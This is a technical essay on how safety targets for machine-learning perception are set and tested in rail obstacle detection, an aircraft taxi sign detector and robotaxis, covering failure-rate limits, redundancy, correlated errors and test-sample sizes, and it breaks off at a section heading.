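EU rules let a railway justify a new system by following recognised codes of practice, by comparing it with a similar system that is already acceptably safe, or by calculating the risk. No code yet covers AI obstacle detection. For risk calculations, Tagiew gives targets of less than 10⁻⁷ per hour for accidents that kill one person and 10⁻⁹ per hour for accidents that kill more.

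A German research project called ATO-RISK attempted such an analysis but had too little data to do it entirely with numbers. According to the proceedings of the Scientific Railway Signalling Symposium (2023), the project sorted possible accidents into broad severity classes and checked the results against estimates of human error.

The other option is to compare the system with a human driver, which Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, consider legally sound. They published data on 711 reactions from 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. The drivers sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube on or near the track, at speeds of 40, 100 or 160 km/h. The data include reaction times and distances, but not how many cubes the drivers missed, which a limit on failures per demand would require. Some drivers met eight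 cubes in about half an hour, far more than in normal work, so they were probably unusually alert.

Tagiew and Balaji also cite an analysis of two years of accident data from an unnamed European region. It found that drivers could avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and 12% in all conditions. A driver may see an obstacle in time to sound the horn but not to stop, so the 12% figure does not mean that drivers overlook 88% of obstacles.

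For similar reasons, Tagiew thinks a simple miss rate is a poor measure and proposes reporting how far the train still is from obstacles when the system has detected a given percentage of them. A detector that finds every person, but only at 50 metres, has a miss rate of zero, yet a train at 130 km/h covers that distance in 1.4 seconds, which is too little time to stop.

### Giving the model a share of the limit

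In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband, of the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, suggest a way to fit machine learning into the existing limits. Developers normally leave the whole numerical limit for random hardware failures. Braband and Schäbe would count a trained model's errors as random failures too, and reserve part of the limit for them. They argue that a trained model is a statistical model fitted to a sample of data, so it will have some probability of error.

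Their worked example uses failures per demand. A system measures one number for each object, and classes the object as "left" if the number is no higher than a threshold *z* and "right" if it is higher. Suppose it is dangerous to class a left object as right. If the numbers for left objects follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the probability of this error is

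α = 1 − Φ((*z* − *m*)/*s*),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a certain value. The developers have to estimate *m* and *s* from training examples. To be cautious, they replace each estimate with an upper confidence bound, which has a probability γ of being too low. Braband and Schäbe therefore use α + 2γ as the total probability of a dangerous error.

SIL 1 allows a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of up to 0.1. The researchers give half of this to the hardware and half to the model, and split the model's 0.05 into an α of 0.025 and a γ of 0.0125.

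Continuing their example, suppose 100 left objects have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If these were the true values, a threshold of 1.96 would be enough. But the upper bounds on the mean and standard deviation are 0.23 and 1.19, so the threshold has to be 0.23 + 1.96 × 1.19, or about 2.56. More training examples would bring the threshold closer to 1.96.

SIL 4 allows a PFD of only 10⁻⁴. Splitting this in the same way makes α one in 40,000 and moves the threshold to about 6.1. A hundred examples are too few to measure how often left objects exceed such a high value, so the result depends on the bell curve being accurate far beyond the data. Braband and Schäbe say developers would have to justify this assumption in practice, and they call the example academic. A camera image consists of many thousands of numbers, and nobody knows their joint distribution.

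The same division works for a rate per hour. If a network is allowed half of a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the train meets two obstacles a day, the network can miss at most one obstacle in 1.7 million. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would require testing it on five million obstacles without a miss.

### Are the errors really random?

When a network misses an obstacle, the failure is systematic. The program is fixed, as in Butler and Finelli's flight software, and the randomness comes from its inputs, which here are whatever is on the track. Braband and Schäbe themselves point out that one misclassified training example may indicate a whole group of similar inputs that the model gets wrong.

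A miss rate therefore holds for only one operational profile. Suppose a network misses half of all obstacles in heavy snow and none in other conditions. If one obstacle in 1,000 appears in heavy snow, the miss rate is 5 × 10⁻⁴ per obstacle. On a mountain line where one in 20 does, the same software has a miss rate fifty times higher. Braband and Schäbe accept this restriction and say that all copies of a system must operate in similar environments.

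Network errors can also affect many trains at once. A hardware failure such as a worn relay affects one train, but every train in a fleet may use the same network, so one snowstorm can expose the same weakness in all of them. Adding the network's failure rate to the hardware's can give a correct average, but the average doesn't show that accidents may come in clusters.

### Six channels on a freight train

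*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) calculates whether several mediocre detectors could together meet a strict limit. The design is for freight trains that travel at up to 120 km/h with nobody on board. The paper uses a tolerable hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3, because a freight-train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger-train collision. It reports that ATO-RISK also considered SIL 3 the strictest level necessary.

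The basic unit is a module with two channels, each with its own camera and computer. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing, and the module reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude from published results that neither kind of channel can currently get its miss rate below 2%, and they assume 4% in their main example. If the channels fail independently, a module misses 4% × 4% = 0.16% of obstacles.

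The train has three modules with different training and different software, and it brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear. It fails to react only if all six channels miss the obstacle. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that an obstacle or a degraded image occurs twice a day, which leads to these rates:

| Design | Misses per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
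| One module (two channels) | 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two modules | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three modules | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Only three modules meet the limit, by a factor of nearly 300. (Gleirscher and colleagues give 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for one module, but their own inputs produce the figure in the table.)

The method is attractive because a few thousand images are enough to check a 4% miss rate, whereas testing the complete system's miss rate directly would take about 730 million obstacles without a miss. The smaller test is sufficient only if misses are independent, which Knight and Leveson's experiment gives good reason to doubt.

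Gleirscher and colleagues propose using an algorithm to identify which pixels each channel relied on for its answer, then a statistical test to check whether the two sets are related. If they are, the developers retrain or redesign the network. This could catch two channels that process images in the same way, but it does not directly measure whether they miss the same obstacles. Any method that uses an ordinary camera may have difficulty detecting a person in dark clothes against a dark embankment.

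They treat bad weather as a common-cause failure that the design cannot avoid. Fog, snow or a sandstorm can blind all the cameras, but they expect at least one channel to detect that its images are useless, which would stop the train. They therefore leave weather out of the independence test. That seems reasonable for thick fog, but thin fog could hide a distant person while the rest of the image looks normal.

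Even rare shared misses would account for most of the dangerous failures. If all six channels miss one obstacle in 1,000 for the same reason, the train has 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, more than 800 times the limit of 10⁻⁷. To stay within the limit, the channels can all miss no more than about one obstacle in 830,000. The designers therefore still have to justify a failure rate of roughly one in a million per demand, which would take 2.5 million test obstacles at 95% confidence. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar or lidar, which should help because these sensors have different weaknesses from cameras.

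EN 50129, the railway standard for electronic signalling systems, accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, so the extra networks would earn no credit. Gleirscher and colleagues propose using ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, instead. It allows a safety case to include the remaining errors of machine learning, but it sets no numerical limits for them.

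Six channels also produce more false alarms than one, because any of them can stop the train. Tagiew cites a suggested limit of one false emergency stop in 10,000 hours. If the six channels share this limit equally, each may cause one false stop in 60,000 hours. At ten images a second, that is about one false alarm in two billion images, assuming that one image is enough to trigger the brakes.

### The safe.trAIn project

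A publicly funded German project, *safe.trAIn*, chose a far looser target for a driverless regional train. Marc Zeller of Siemens, presenting the results in April 2025, said the aim was to be "overall as good as driver", which the project translated into a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 1% (Zeller, 2025). The project set a limit per demand because regional trains rarely encounter obstacles. Zeller equates the PFD with the share of real obstacles that the system fails to detect.

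A PFD of 1% is on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2 and is 10,000 times looser than one in a million per demand. About 300 test scenarios without a miss would support a PFD of 1% at 95% confidence. With two obstacles a day, as in the freight-train calculation, a train that just met this target would miss one every 50 days on average. To stay within 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, it could meet only one obstacle in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous running. A regulator would need good data on how often obstacles appear before deciding whether 1% is acceptable.

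The project's design combines cameras with lidar, and AI detectors with a conventional one. Monitors check for inputs outside the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. One monitor correctly flagged a shopping trolley. The safety case also relies on the development process, tests with real and simulated data, and evidence that the networks give the right answers for the right reasons.

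Engineers used that last kind of evidence to check whether a network had learned the concepts "vehicle on rail" and "human on rail". It had learned both, but the two concepts had identical scores for the "obstacle" class. This was a warning sign because it suggested that the network was relying on something in the surroundings common to both.

Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) report in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that the project listed 22 AI-related safety concerns and found suitable methods for most of them. It could not show that simulated data were close enough to reality, or that the detector was reliable in rare situations. It did not address how to measure and monitor the networks' uncertainty, and had not yet applied existing methods for detecting when real conditions drift from the training data. Zeller gives 1% as a target, not a measured result, and these gaps affect even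 that target, because a miss rate measured in simulation may not hold on a real line, and 300 scenarios will include few rare situations.

### Standards and approval

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, compare the tolerable hazard rates with the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for, and conclude that the models fall short. Accuracy is measured per decision and hazard rates per hour, so comparing them requires a conversion. At two obstacles a day, a detector that misses 1% of them has 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, 83 times the SIL 1 limit. One that misses 20% exceeds the limit by a factor of about 1,700. Accuracy can also overstate the share of obstacles detected, because obstacles are so rare that a detector which always reported a clear track could be more than 99% accurate.

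The European standard for railway software, EN 50716, already has provisions on machine learning. A draft amendment from April 2026, reproduced in part in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, would clarify them without adding technical requirements, so it will not supply a limit for missed obstacles. It explains, for instance, that the standard's table of software architecture techniques applies to software that runs on the railway, not directly to AI tools that help engineers write or test code. If a trained model performs a function with a SIL, the ordinary software around it must still meet the standard, and developers need further methods for the trained part.

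The draft lists four problems that nobody can yet be confident of solving, even with techniques now under development. They include adversarial attacks, which fool a model with small changes to its input, and models that learn correlations instead of causes. The others are difficulties with training data, verification and validation, which also arise under IEC 61508. The comment period closed on 26 June 2026, and iTeh Standards lists April 2027 as the publication date.

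No AI obstacle detector appears to have replaced the driver in approved service on an open main line. In a 2025 overview, Zeller classed such systems as research and development, with no product available. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues write that railways do not currently use AI for safety-critical tasks such as detecting obstacles on the rails.

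## An airport sign detector: from a flight target to an error rate per image

Aviation regulators limit failures per flight hour, while developers of image-recognition networks usually measure the share of images a network gets wrong. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, by Pai (2025) of NASA's Ames Research Center, derives a maximum error rate per image from a maximum failure rate per flight hour. Its example is a camera system that warns pilots of No Entry signs at airports. The network can miss the sign in one image in ten and the system will still meet its safety target. This holds only if a miss in one image doesn't make a miss in the next more likely, but in video it usually does.

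### From flight hours to missed signs

The system comes from a case study by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. An onboard camera films the view ahead while the aircraft taxis. A neural network checks each image for a No Entry sign, and a simple program combines the results from several images. If the program confirms a sign, the system alerts the crew. It can also apply the brakes, but Pai analyses only the alert.

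Pilots are supposed to look out for the signs themselves, so the alert matters only if they are distracted. The case study therefore classes a failure of the alert as minor and allows 10⁻³ failures per flight hour, a thousand times the rate of one in a million per hour. It divides this allowance among the possible causes using a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures can cause a larger one. It allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. An average flight passes two signs, so the case study halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, which in effect allows the system to miss one sign in 5,000.

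IEC 61508 would use the hourly failure rate here, because an aircraft that passes two signs in a four-hour flight places far more than one demand a year on the detector. Missing one sign in 5,000 means one miss per 10,000 flight hours, ten times the SIL 1 limit. As a probability of failure on demand, the same 2 × 10⁻⁴ would fall in the SIL 3 band.

Aviation fault trees normally leave out software errors. Pai includes the network's misses and treats them as random because the program's inputs vary, even though the program itself is fixed. Butler and Finelli gave much the same reason.

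### Six detections in twelve images

At the maximum taxi speed of 30 knots, an aircraft covers 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking. Because the system has to work from 85 metres away, it has about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to detect the sign. The network examines twelve images in that time, and the program confirms a sign if at least six of them contain a detection, in any order. The system therefore misses a sign when the network misses it in seven or more images.

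Let *p* be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If misses are independent, the number of misses in twelve images follows the binomial distribution, and the probability of missing the sign altogether is

P = Σ C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to *i* = 12.

C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* images are the misses. For seven misses there are 792 ways. (Two of the paper's equations have *n* − 1 as the last exponent, but Pai's results match *n* − *i*, as here.)

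P reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 12.4%. Pai leaves a margin and requires the network to miss no more than 10% of images, which makes P about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one sign in 20,000.

The number of detections required is a design choice. Requiring seven would lower the highest tolerable miss rate to between 8% and 9%, while requiring five would raise it to about 17%. Dmitriev and colleagues chose five detections and a miss rate of up to 19%, using a different distribution. Their system would miss four signs in 10,000 by the binomial formula, which is twice the limit. Requiring fewer detections also makes false alarms more likely. Pai assumes that nothing else at the airport looks like a No Entry sign, and acknowledges that leaving out false alarms makes the requirements too optimistic.

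A limit of one missed sign in a million looks easy to reach by the same formula, because the network could miss up to about 5.5% of images. This target is 200 times stricter than Pai's, but it cuts the highest tolerable miss rate by only a little over half, since the vote makes P vary with roughly the seventh power of *p*.

### How many test images

Pai also translates the limit into machine-learning terms. For a yes-or-no classifier, the probability of failure is the generalisation error, which is the average error on inputs outside the model's training data. The network therefore needs a recall of at least 90%, meaning it must detect the sign in at least 90% of test images that contain one.

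The recall measured in a test is only an estimate. To decide how many images the test needs, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value:

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured and true miss rates, and δ is the highest acceptable chance of a bigger gap. Pai sets ε at 0.012, half the difference between 12.4% and 10%, and δ at 0.001. These values require 26,393 independent samples. If the network misses 10% of them, the tester can be 99.9% confident that its true miss rate is no higher than 11.2%.

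Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution, so it requires more data than necessary. Pai suggests that a normal approximation would need fewer samples, about 6,800 for a true miss rate near 10%. For the limit of one missed sign in a million, a developer might require a miss rate of 4.5% to leave a margin below 5.5%. Hoeffding's inequality would then require about 152,000 images with the same δ.

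The 26,393 images need to be independent, and images from the same encounter with a sign are not. At twelve images per encounter, they would come from only about 2,200 encounters. Even if the system confirmed the sign every time, 2,200 encounters would support an upper limit of 1.4 × 10⁻³ failures per sign at 95% confidence, seven times the target. If testers instead took one image from each of 26,393 encounters, the samples might well be independent, but the test could not show whether the system misses several images in a row.

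### Signs that the network always misses

Twelve images taken within 1.2 seconds have the same sign, weather and camera lens in common. Suppose that one sign in 10,000 has so much dirt or glare on it, or such an unusual design, that the network misses it in every image. The system then misses at least one sign in 10,000, however well the network does on the others:

| Miss rate per image, other signs | Missed signs if all misses are independent | Missed signs if the network also misses one sign in 10,000 every time |
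|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 4.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 12.4% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5.5% | 9.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1% | 7.6 × 10⁻¹² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

At a miss rate of 10%, the system still meets Pai's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Its failure rate is 100 times too high for a limit of one in a million, and improving the network on ordinary signs doesn't help. The recall test would not reveal the problem, because the hidden signs raise the overall miss rate only from 5.50% to 5.51%.

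A condition can make the system exceed Pai's limit without hiding the sign completely. If one sign in 100 is in glare, and the network misses 40% of images in glare, the system misses 16% of those signs even if the misses within the glare are independent. That alone adds 1.6 × 10⁻³ to the probability of missing a sign, which is eight times Pai's limit. The network's overall miss rate can still be 10% if it misses 9.7% of images in other conditions.

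### Pai's defence of independence

Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated, and offers two main arguments for using the binomial formula anyway.

Pai argues that random misses lie between two extremes, a network that always detects the sign and one that always misses it. Pai concludes that requirements based on random misses are the "tolerable worst-case", and that any network verified to meet them will also meet the safety target. This doesn't follow, because two networks with the same miss rate per image can miss very different numbers of signs. At a miss rate of 10%, a network fails to detect the sign in an average of 1.2 images out of twelve. If no sign had more than two misses, the system would never miss a sign. If every sign with any misses had seven, it would miss 17% of signs, more than 800 times the limit. If misses were independent, it would miss one sign in 20,000,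 which is close to the best case.

The other argument is more convincing. Pai uses the binomial formula only to set requirements, and says that testers must verify them with realistic image sequences, whose images are not independent. The requirements include the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. A tester who checked that limit directly on whole encounters could discover that misses occur in runs of consecutive images. But the safety evidence would then come from the encounters, and the 10% limit would mainly be a target for developers.

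Testing whole encounters takes much longer. By the formula for failure-free tests, the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ requires about 15,000 encounters without a missed sign at 95% confidence, and a limit of one in a million requires three million. If 100 aircraft each made three flights a day with the camera recording, they would pass 600 signs a day and need 25 days for the first test and almost 14 years for the second. Even these tests would provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent encounters, because an airline's aircraft pass the same signs repeatedly.

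A developer who assumed nothing about the pattern of misses would need a much stricter limit per image, about one miss in 1.7 million, to guarantee no more than one missed sign in a million. The vote would then provide no guaranteed benefit.

### Runs of errors

The harmful event in this example is a run of errors, so accuracy on single images does not determine whether the system is safe. A network that missed every other image would have a recall of only 50%, yet the program would confirm every sign, because six detections in twelve are enough. A network that missed one image in 10,000 would have excellent recall, but if those misses were all of the same few signs, the system would still miss one sign in 10,000.

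Research on automated driving supports this point. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found in simulations that the length of the gaps between detections affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate. A vehicle with a low detection rate could still avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which tracking software loses a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

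Developers can still use per-image rates if they measure them separately for each condition. *The missing link* (2021), which proposes a structure for arguing that a driving system's perception is safe, treats errors as independent only within a stated condition, such as rain. For the sign detector, a developer would estimate a miss rate for each condition, such as rain, glare or dirty signs, apply the binomial formula to each rate, and weight the results by how common the conditions are. This would account for the glare in the earlier example but not for a condition that nobody had listed. With a limit of one in a million, even conditions that affect one sign in 100,000 matter.

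Pai proposes one measure for whole sequences, a "tolerable miss ratio" of 18.7% of the images in each group of twelve. This is the average number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by twelve. It would be too severe as a strict limit, because a network with independent misses at a rate of exactly 10% would exceed it on about 11% of signs. But exceeding it on many more signs than that could be a warning that misses are bunching together.

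### What aviation guidance asks for

The official documents on machine learning in aviation that come closest to asking for a derivation like Pai's are those of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Issue 02 of an EASA concept paper, published in March 2024, anticipates future rules but is not binding. When a safety assessment must be quantitative, EASA expects the model's performance metrics to give a conservative estimate of how often the machine-learning component will fail. It also expects developers to add margins for the gap between performance in training and in use, then work out how later processing, such as a vote, changes the failure probability.

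EASA does not prescribe a formula, and it says in a footnote that relating machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation. Pai likewise found that the concept paper does not explain how to derive a valid model requirement from a safety target. *AI Safety* (2025), a paper for the European Rotorcraft Forum, responds to the same request by linking the metrics of a yes-or-no classifier to its failure modes.

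Two warnings in the concept paper apply to the sign detector. The first is that the error rates are averages, so developers should look for regions of the operational design domain where errors are unusually common. The second is that developers who duplicate a function to improve reliability should make sure it does, for example by checking that the duplicates' errors are uncorrelated. The same check makes sense for successive images.

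For now, EASA would accept machine learning only below the top two assurance levels, which normally apply to software whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The strictest limit that remains is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, for major failure conditions, which is ten times looser than one in a million per hour.

EASA has since moved towards formal rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07) and gave the public three months to comment (AIN, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025). In June 2026 it released a draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to advanced automation and to further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error (EASA announcement, 2026). In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) called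 for "a clear link to the aviation safety assessment", but gave no numerical limit or method.

Since 2019, a joint industry committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been writing a more detailed standard. It will be called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, and will cover how to develop and check aircraft systems that contain machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and the supporting information and worked examples are expected in June 2027. Pai says that parts of the sign-detector work have informed the committee, and expects that developers will eventually have to relate safety targets to model performance. The published timetables do not show whether the standard will require a particular calculation.

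The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) does not require a numerical link. It explains that nobody can trace a network's learned weights back to the requirements for the aircraft, as engineers do with the details of a conventional design. The FAA plans to start with uses whose failure would have minor effects, agree on criteria with each applicant, and develop general guidance from the experience. It thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical uses might be possible in three to five years, for networks that stop learning before they enter service.

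The FAA is also exploring a different kind of evidence, called Overarching Properties. A developer argues that the intended behaviour is right, that the system carries it out correctly, and that anything else the system does is harmless. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues applied this approach to an AI system that helps line up an aircraft with the runway. For the sign detector, a developer would have to address the hidden signs by explaining why the network would not keep missing the same sign, or why the crew would be safe if it did.

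## Robotaxis: measuring safety on public roads

Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, have a long record of real use, unlike the sign detector and the train's obstacle detector. Operators usually report crashes per mile, while engineering standards and EU guidance use rates per hour. British law and new UN rules compare the car with a good human driver and give no number. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, has driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, with far fewer injury crashes than people would have over the same distance. That is still too little driving to show that its cars also reduce deaths.

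### Faulty parts and flawed perception

ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could arise, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. These ratings determine the hazard's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, where D is the strictest. For ASIL D, random hardware failures should violate a safety goal, such as "do not brake without cause", at a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is a hundred times stricter than one in a million per hour and equal to the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. The limit for ASIL C is 10⁻⁷ per hour. A robotaxi has no driver to step in, which pushes many of its hazards towards the higher levels.

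These limits apply only to hardware. Software developers follow prescribed practices instead, as under IEC 61508. But a robotaxi can also hit someone when every part works and the code does what its programmers intended. A separate standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers this kind of harm. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, attributes it to either an inadequate specification, for example because nobody thought of a certain traffic situation, or an inadequate implementation, for example because the sensors cannot detect objects far enough away in fog.

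ISO 21448 requires developers to look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, such as a low sun behind a traffic light. They must then improve the design or restrict where the car may drive, test the car in known dangerous situations, and search for unknown ones. Before release, they set a criterion for the remaining risk and derive validation targets from it, such as a number of miles to drive without a certain event. The standard lets developers choose the number. They must also monitor the cars in use.

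ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for AI components in road vehicles, but it doesn't set a failure rate either. Developers derive safety requirements for a trained model from those for the whole vehicle, specify what the training and test data must contain, and test the model against the requirements. They then write an argument, backed by evidence, for why the model's remaining errors are acceptable, and keep checking that argument after release.

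### One death in ten million hours

EU Regulation 2022/1426 makes manufacturers define their own criteria for acceptable risk, but a footnote gives an example for the whole vehicle. It suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for bringing a driverless vehicle to market, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre lists injury rates, collision rates and impact energy as possibilities. The Centre also points out that the footnote's figure does not account for how well careful, competent people drive, which the regulation tells manufacturers to consider where data exist.

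Converting the figure into miles requires an average speed. For comparison, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that about 1.2 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2024.

| Average speed | Miles per death at 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | Deaths per 100 million miles | Share of the US rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 150 million | 0.67 | A little over half |
| 25 mph | 250 million | 0.40 | A third |
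| 60 mph | 600 million | 0.17 | A seventh |

A city taxi probably belongs in one of the first two rows. At 25 mph, one death per million hours would mean four deaths per 100 million miles, more than three times the US rate. A limit of one in a million per hour is therefore too weak for road deaths, though it would be a respectable target for many industrial safety functions.

The same limit applied to each decision would allow far more deaths. *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a rough estimate by assuming that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile. One death per 100 million miles is then one fatal decision in 10 billion, whereas one fatal decision in a million would kill someone every 10,000 miles. A commenter objected that drivers do not make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, because they can correct most mistakes with the next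 decision. This objection is sound and also applies to robotaxis, so neither estimate gives a usable limit for a perception network.

The EU regulation also sets requirements for particular situations. For example, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If the pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. These tests can expose a bad design, but passing each one a few dozen times provides almost no evidence about a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

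Most driverless vehicles in the EU are still limited to 1,500 registrations per type each year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made it possible to lift this limit for automated valet parking, in which cars park themselves at low speed. It left the footnote on deaths unchanged. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need five and a half years without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour.

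### Careful and competent drivers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, set out draft principles for applying this test. The principles describe good driving under five themes, which the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) lists as vehicle control, noticing and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to road conditions. The consultation ran until 9 September, and the final principles are due to go before Parliament in 2027.

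A UN forum on vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules require audited safety management, credible testing, monitoring in use, and performance at least as good as a competent human driver's. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes two parallel texts. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, which decide for themselves how to put it into national law. UN Regulation No. 185 will be binding in places that approve vehicles before sale, such as the EU and Japan.

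Regulation No. 185 is still pending. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives the participating countries six months to object, and the regulation will be adopted unless more than a fifth do. Neither text sets a fixed performance figure. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. Guidance on interpreting the rules may follow in March 2027.

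Testing a robotaxi statistically against a "careful and competent" driver requires deciding whose crashes to count. National figures include crashes involving drivers who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. About three in ten US road deaths occur in crashes involving a drunk driver. Leaving those deaths out would reduce the benchmark from 1.2 to roughly 0.84 deaths per 100 million miles.

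In the discussion under alyssavance's post, one commenter argued that robotaxis should be compared with a rested, attentive driver. Another replied that the average driver matters, because robotaxis replace the drivers who are on the road, though that may mean the average taxi driver, who is probably sober. Comparison with the average shows whether replacing human drivers saves lives, but British law and the UN rules use the stricter standard.

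### How many miles it takes

In a 2016 report for RAND, a US research institute, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock asked how much test driving a safety claim would need. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the formula for failure-free tests, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

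Showing that the cars are *better* takes longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement, Volvo's of 5 billion for 50%, and Mobileye's of 30 billion for 99.9%. It criticises all three for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes.

These estimates persuaded many people that road testing could never show whether the cars were safe before they went on sale. Operators launched commercial services without first driving the required miles, then accumulated them in service. In the first half of 2026, Waymo was driving about 50 million miles every three months. At that rate, it covers Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in about 17 months.

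### Waymo's record on injuries

In September 2026, Waymo reported on more than 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, up to the end of June. It estimated that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with an injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or worse. Injury crashes were 93% lower for pedestrians, 86% lower for cyclists and 82% lower for motorcyclists. The counts include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault.

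An earlier peer-reviewed comparison covered 56 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* summarises its findings as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer crashes at intersections and 92% fewer with pedestrians.

A percentage reduction is hard to judge without the number of crashes behind it. For the period up to March 2026, Waymo reported 94% fewer serious crashes, a reduction of 47, which means three crashes where human drivers would have had 50. The table derives crash counts from the published reductions in the same way and adds approximate 95% confidence intervals. For the 56-million-mile comparison, it assumes the same human crash rate per mile as in the later data.

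| Crashes | Miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 56 million | About 2 | About 13 | 85% | 44% to 98% |
| Serious injury or worse | 221 million | 3 | 50 | 94% | 82% to 99% |
| Any injury | 270 million | About 185 | About 1,026 | 82% | 79% to 84% |

The intervals assume that the human benchmark is exact and that crashes are independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. Even so, the difference is too large to be due to chance.

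Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes in 270 million miles, or 0.7 per million miles, compared with 3.8 for the human benchmark. That is below one in a million per mile, but at 25 mph it is about 17 per million hours. This would be too many even for SIL 1 if every crash counted as a dangerous failure of the car, although in many of them another driver hit the Waymo car.

### How fair is the comparison?

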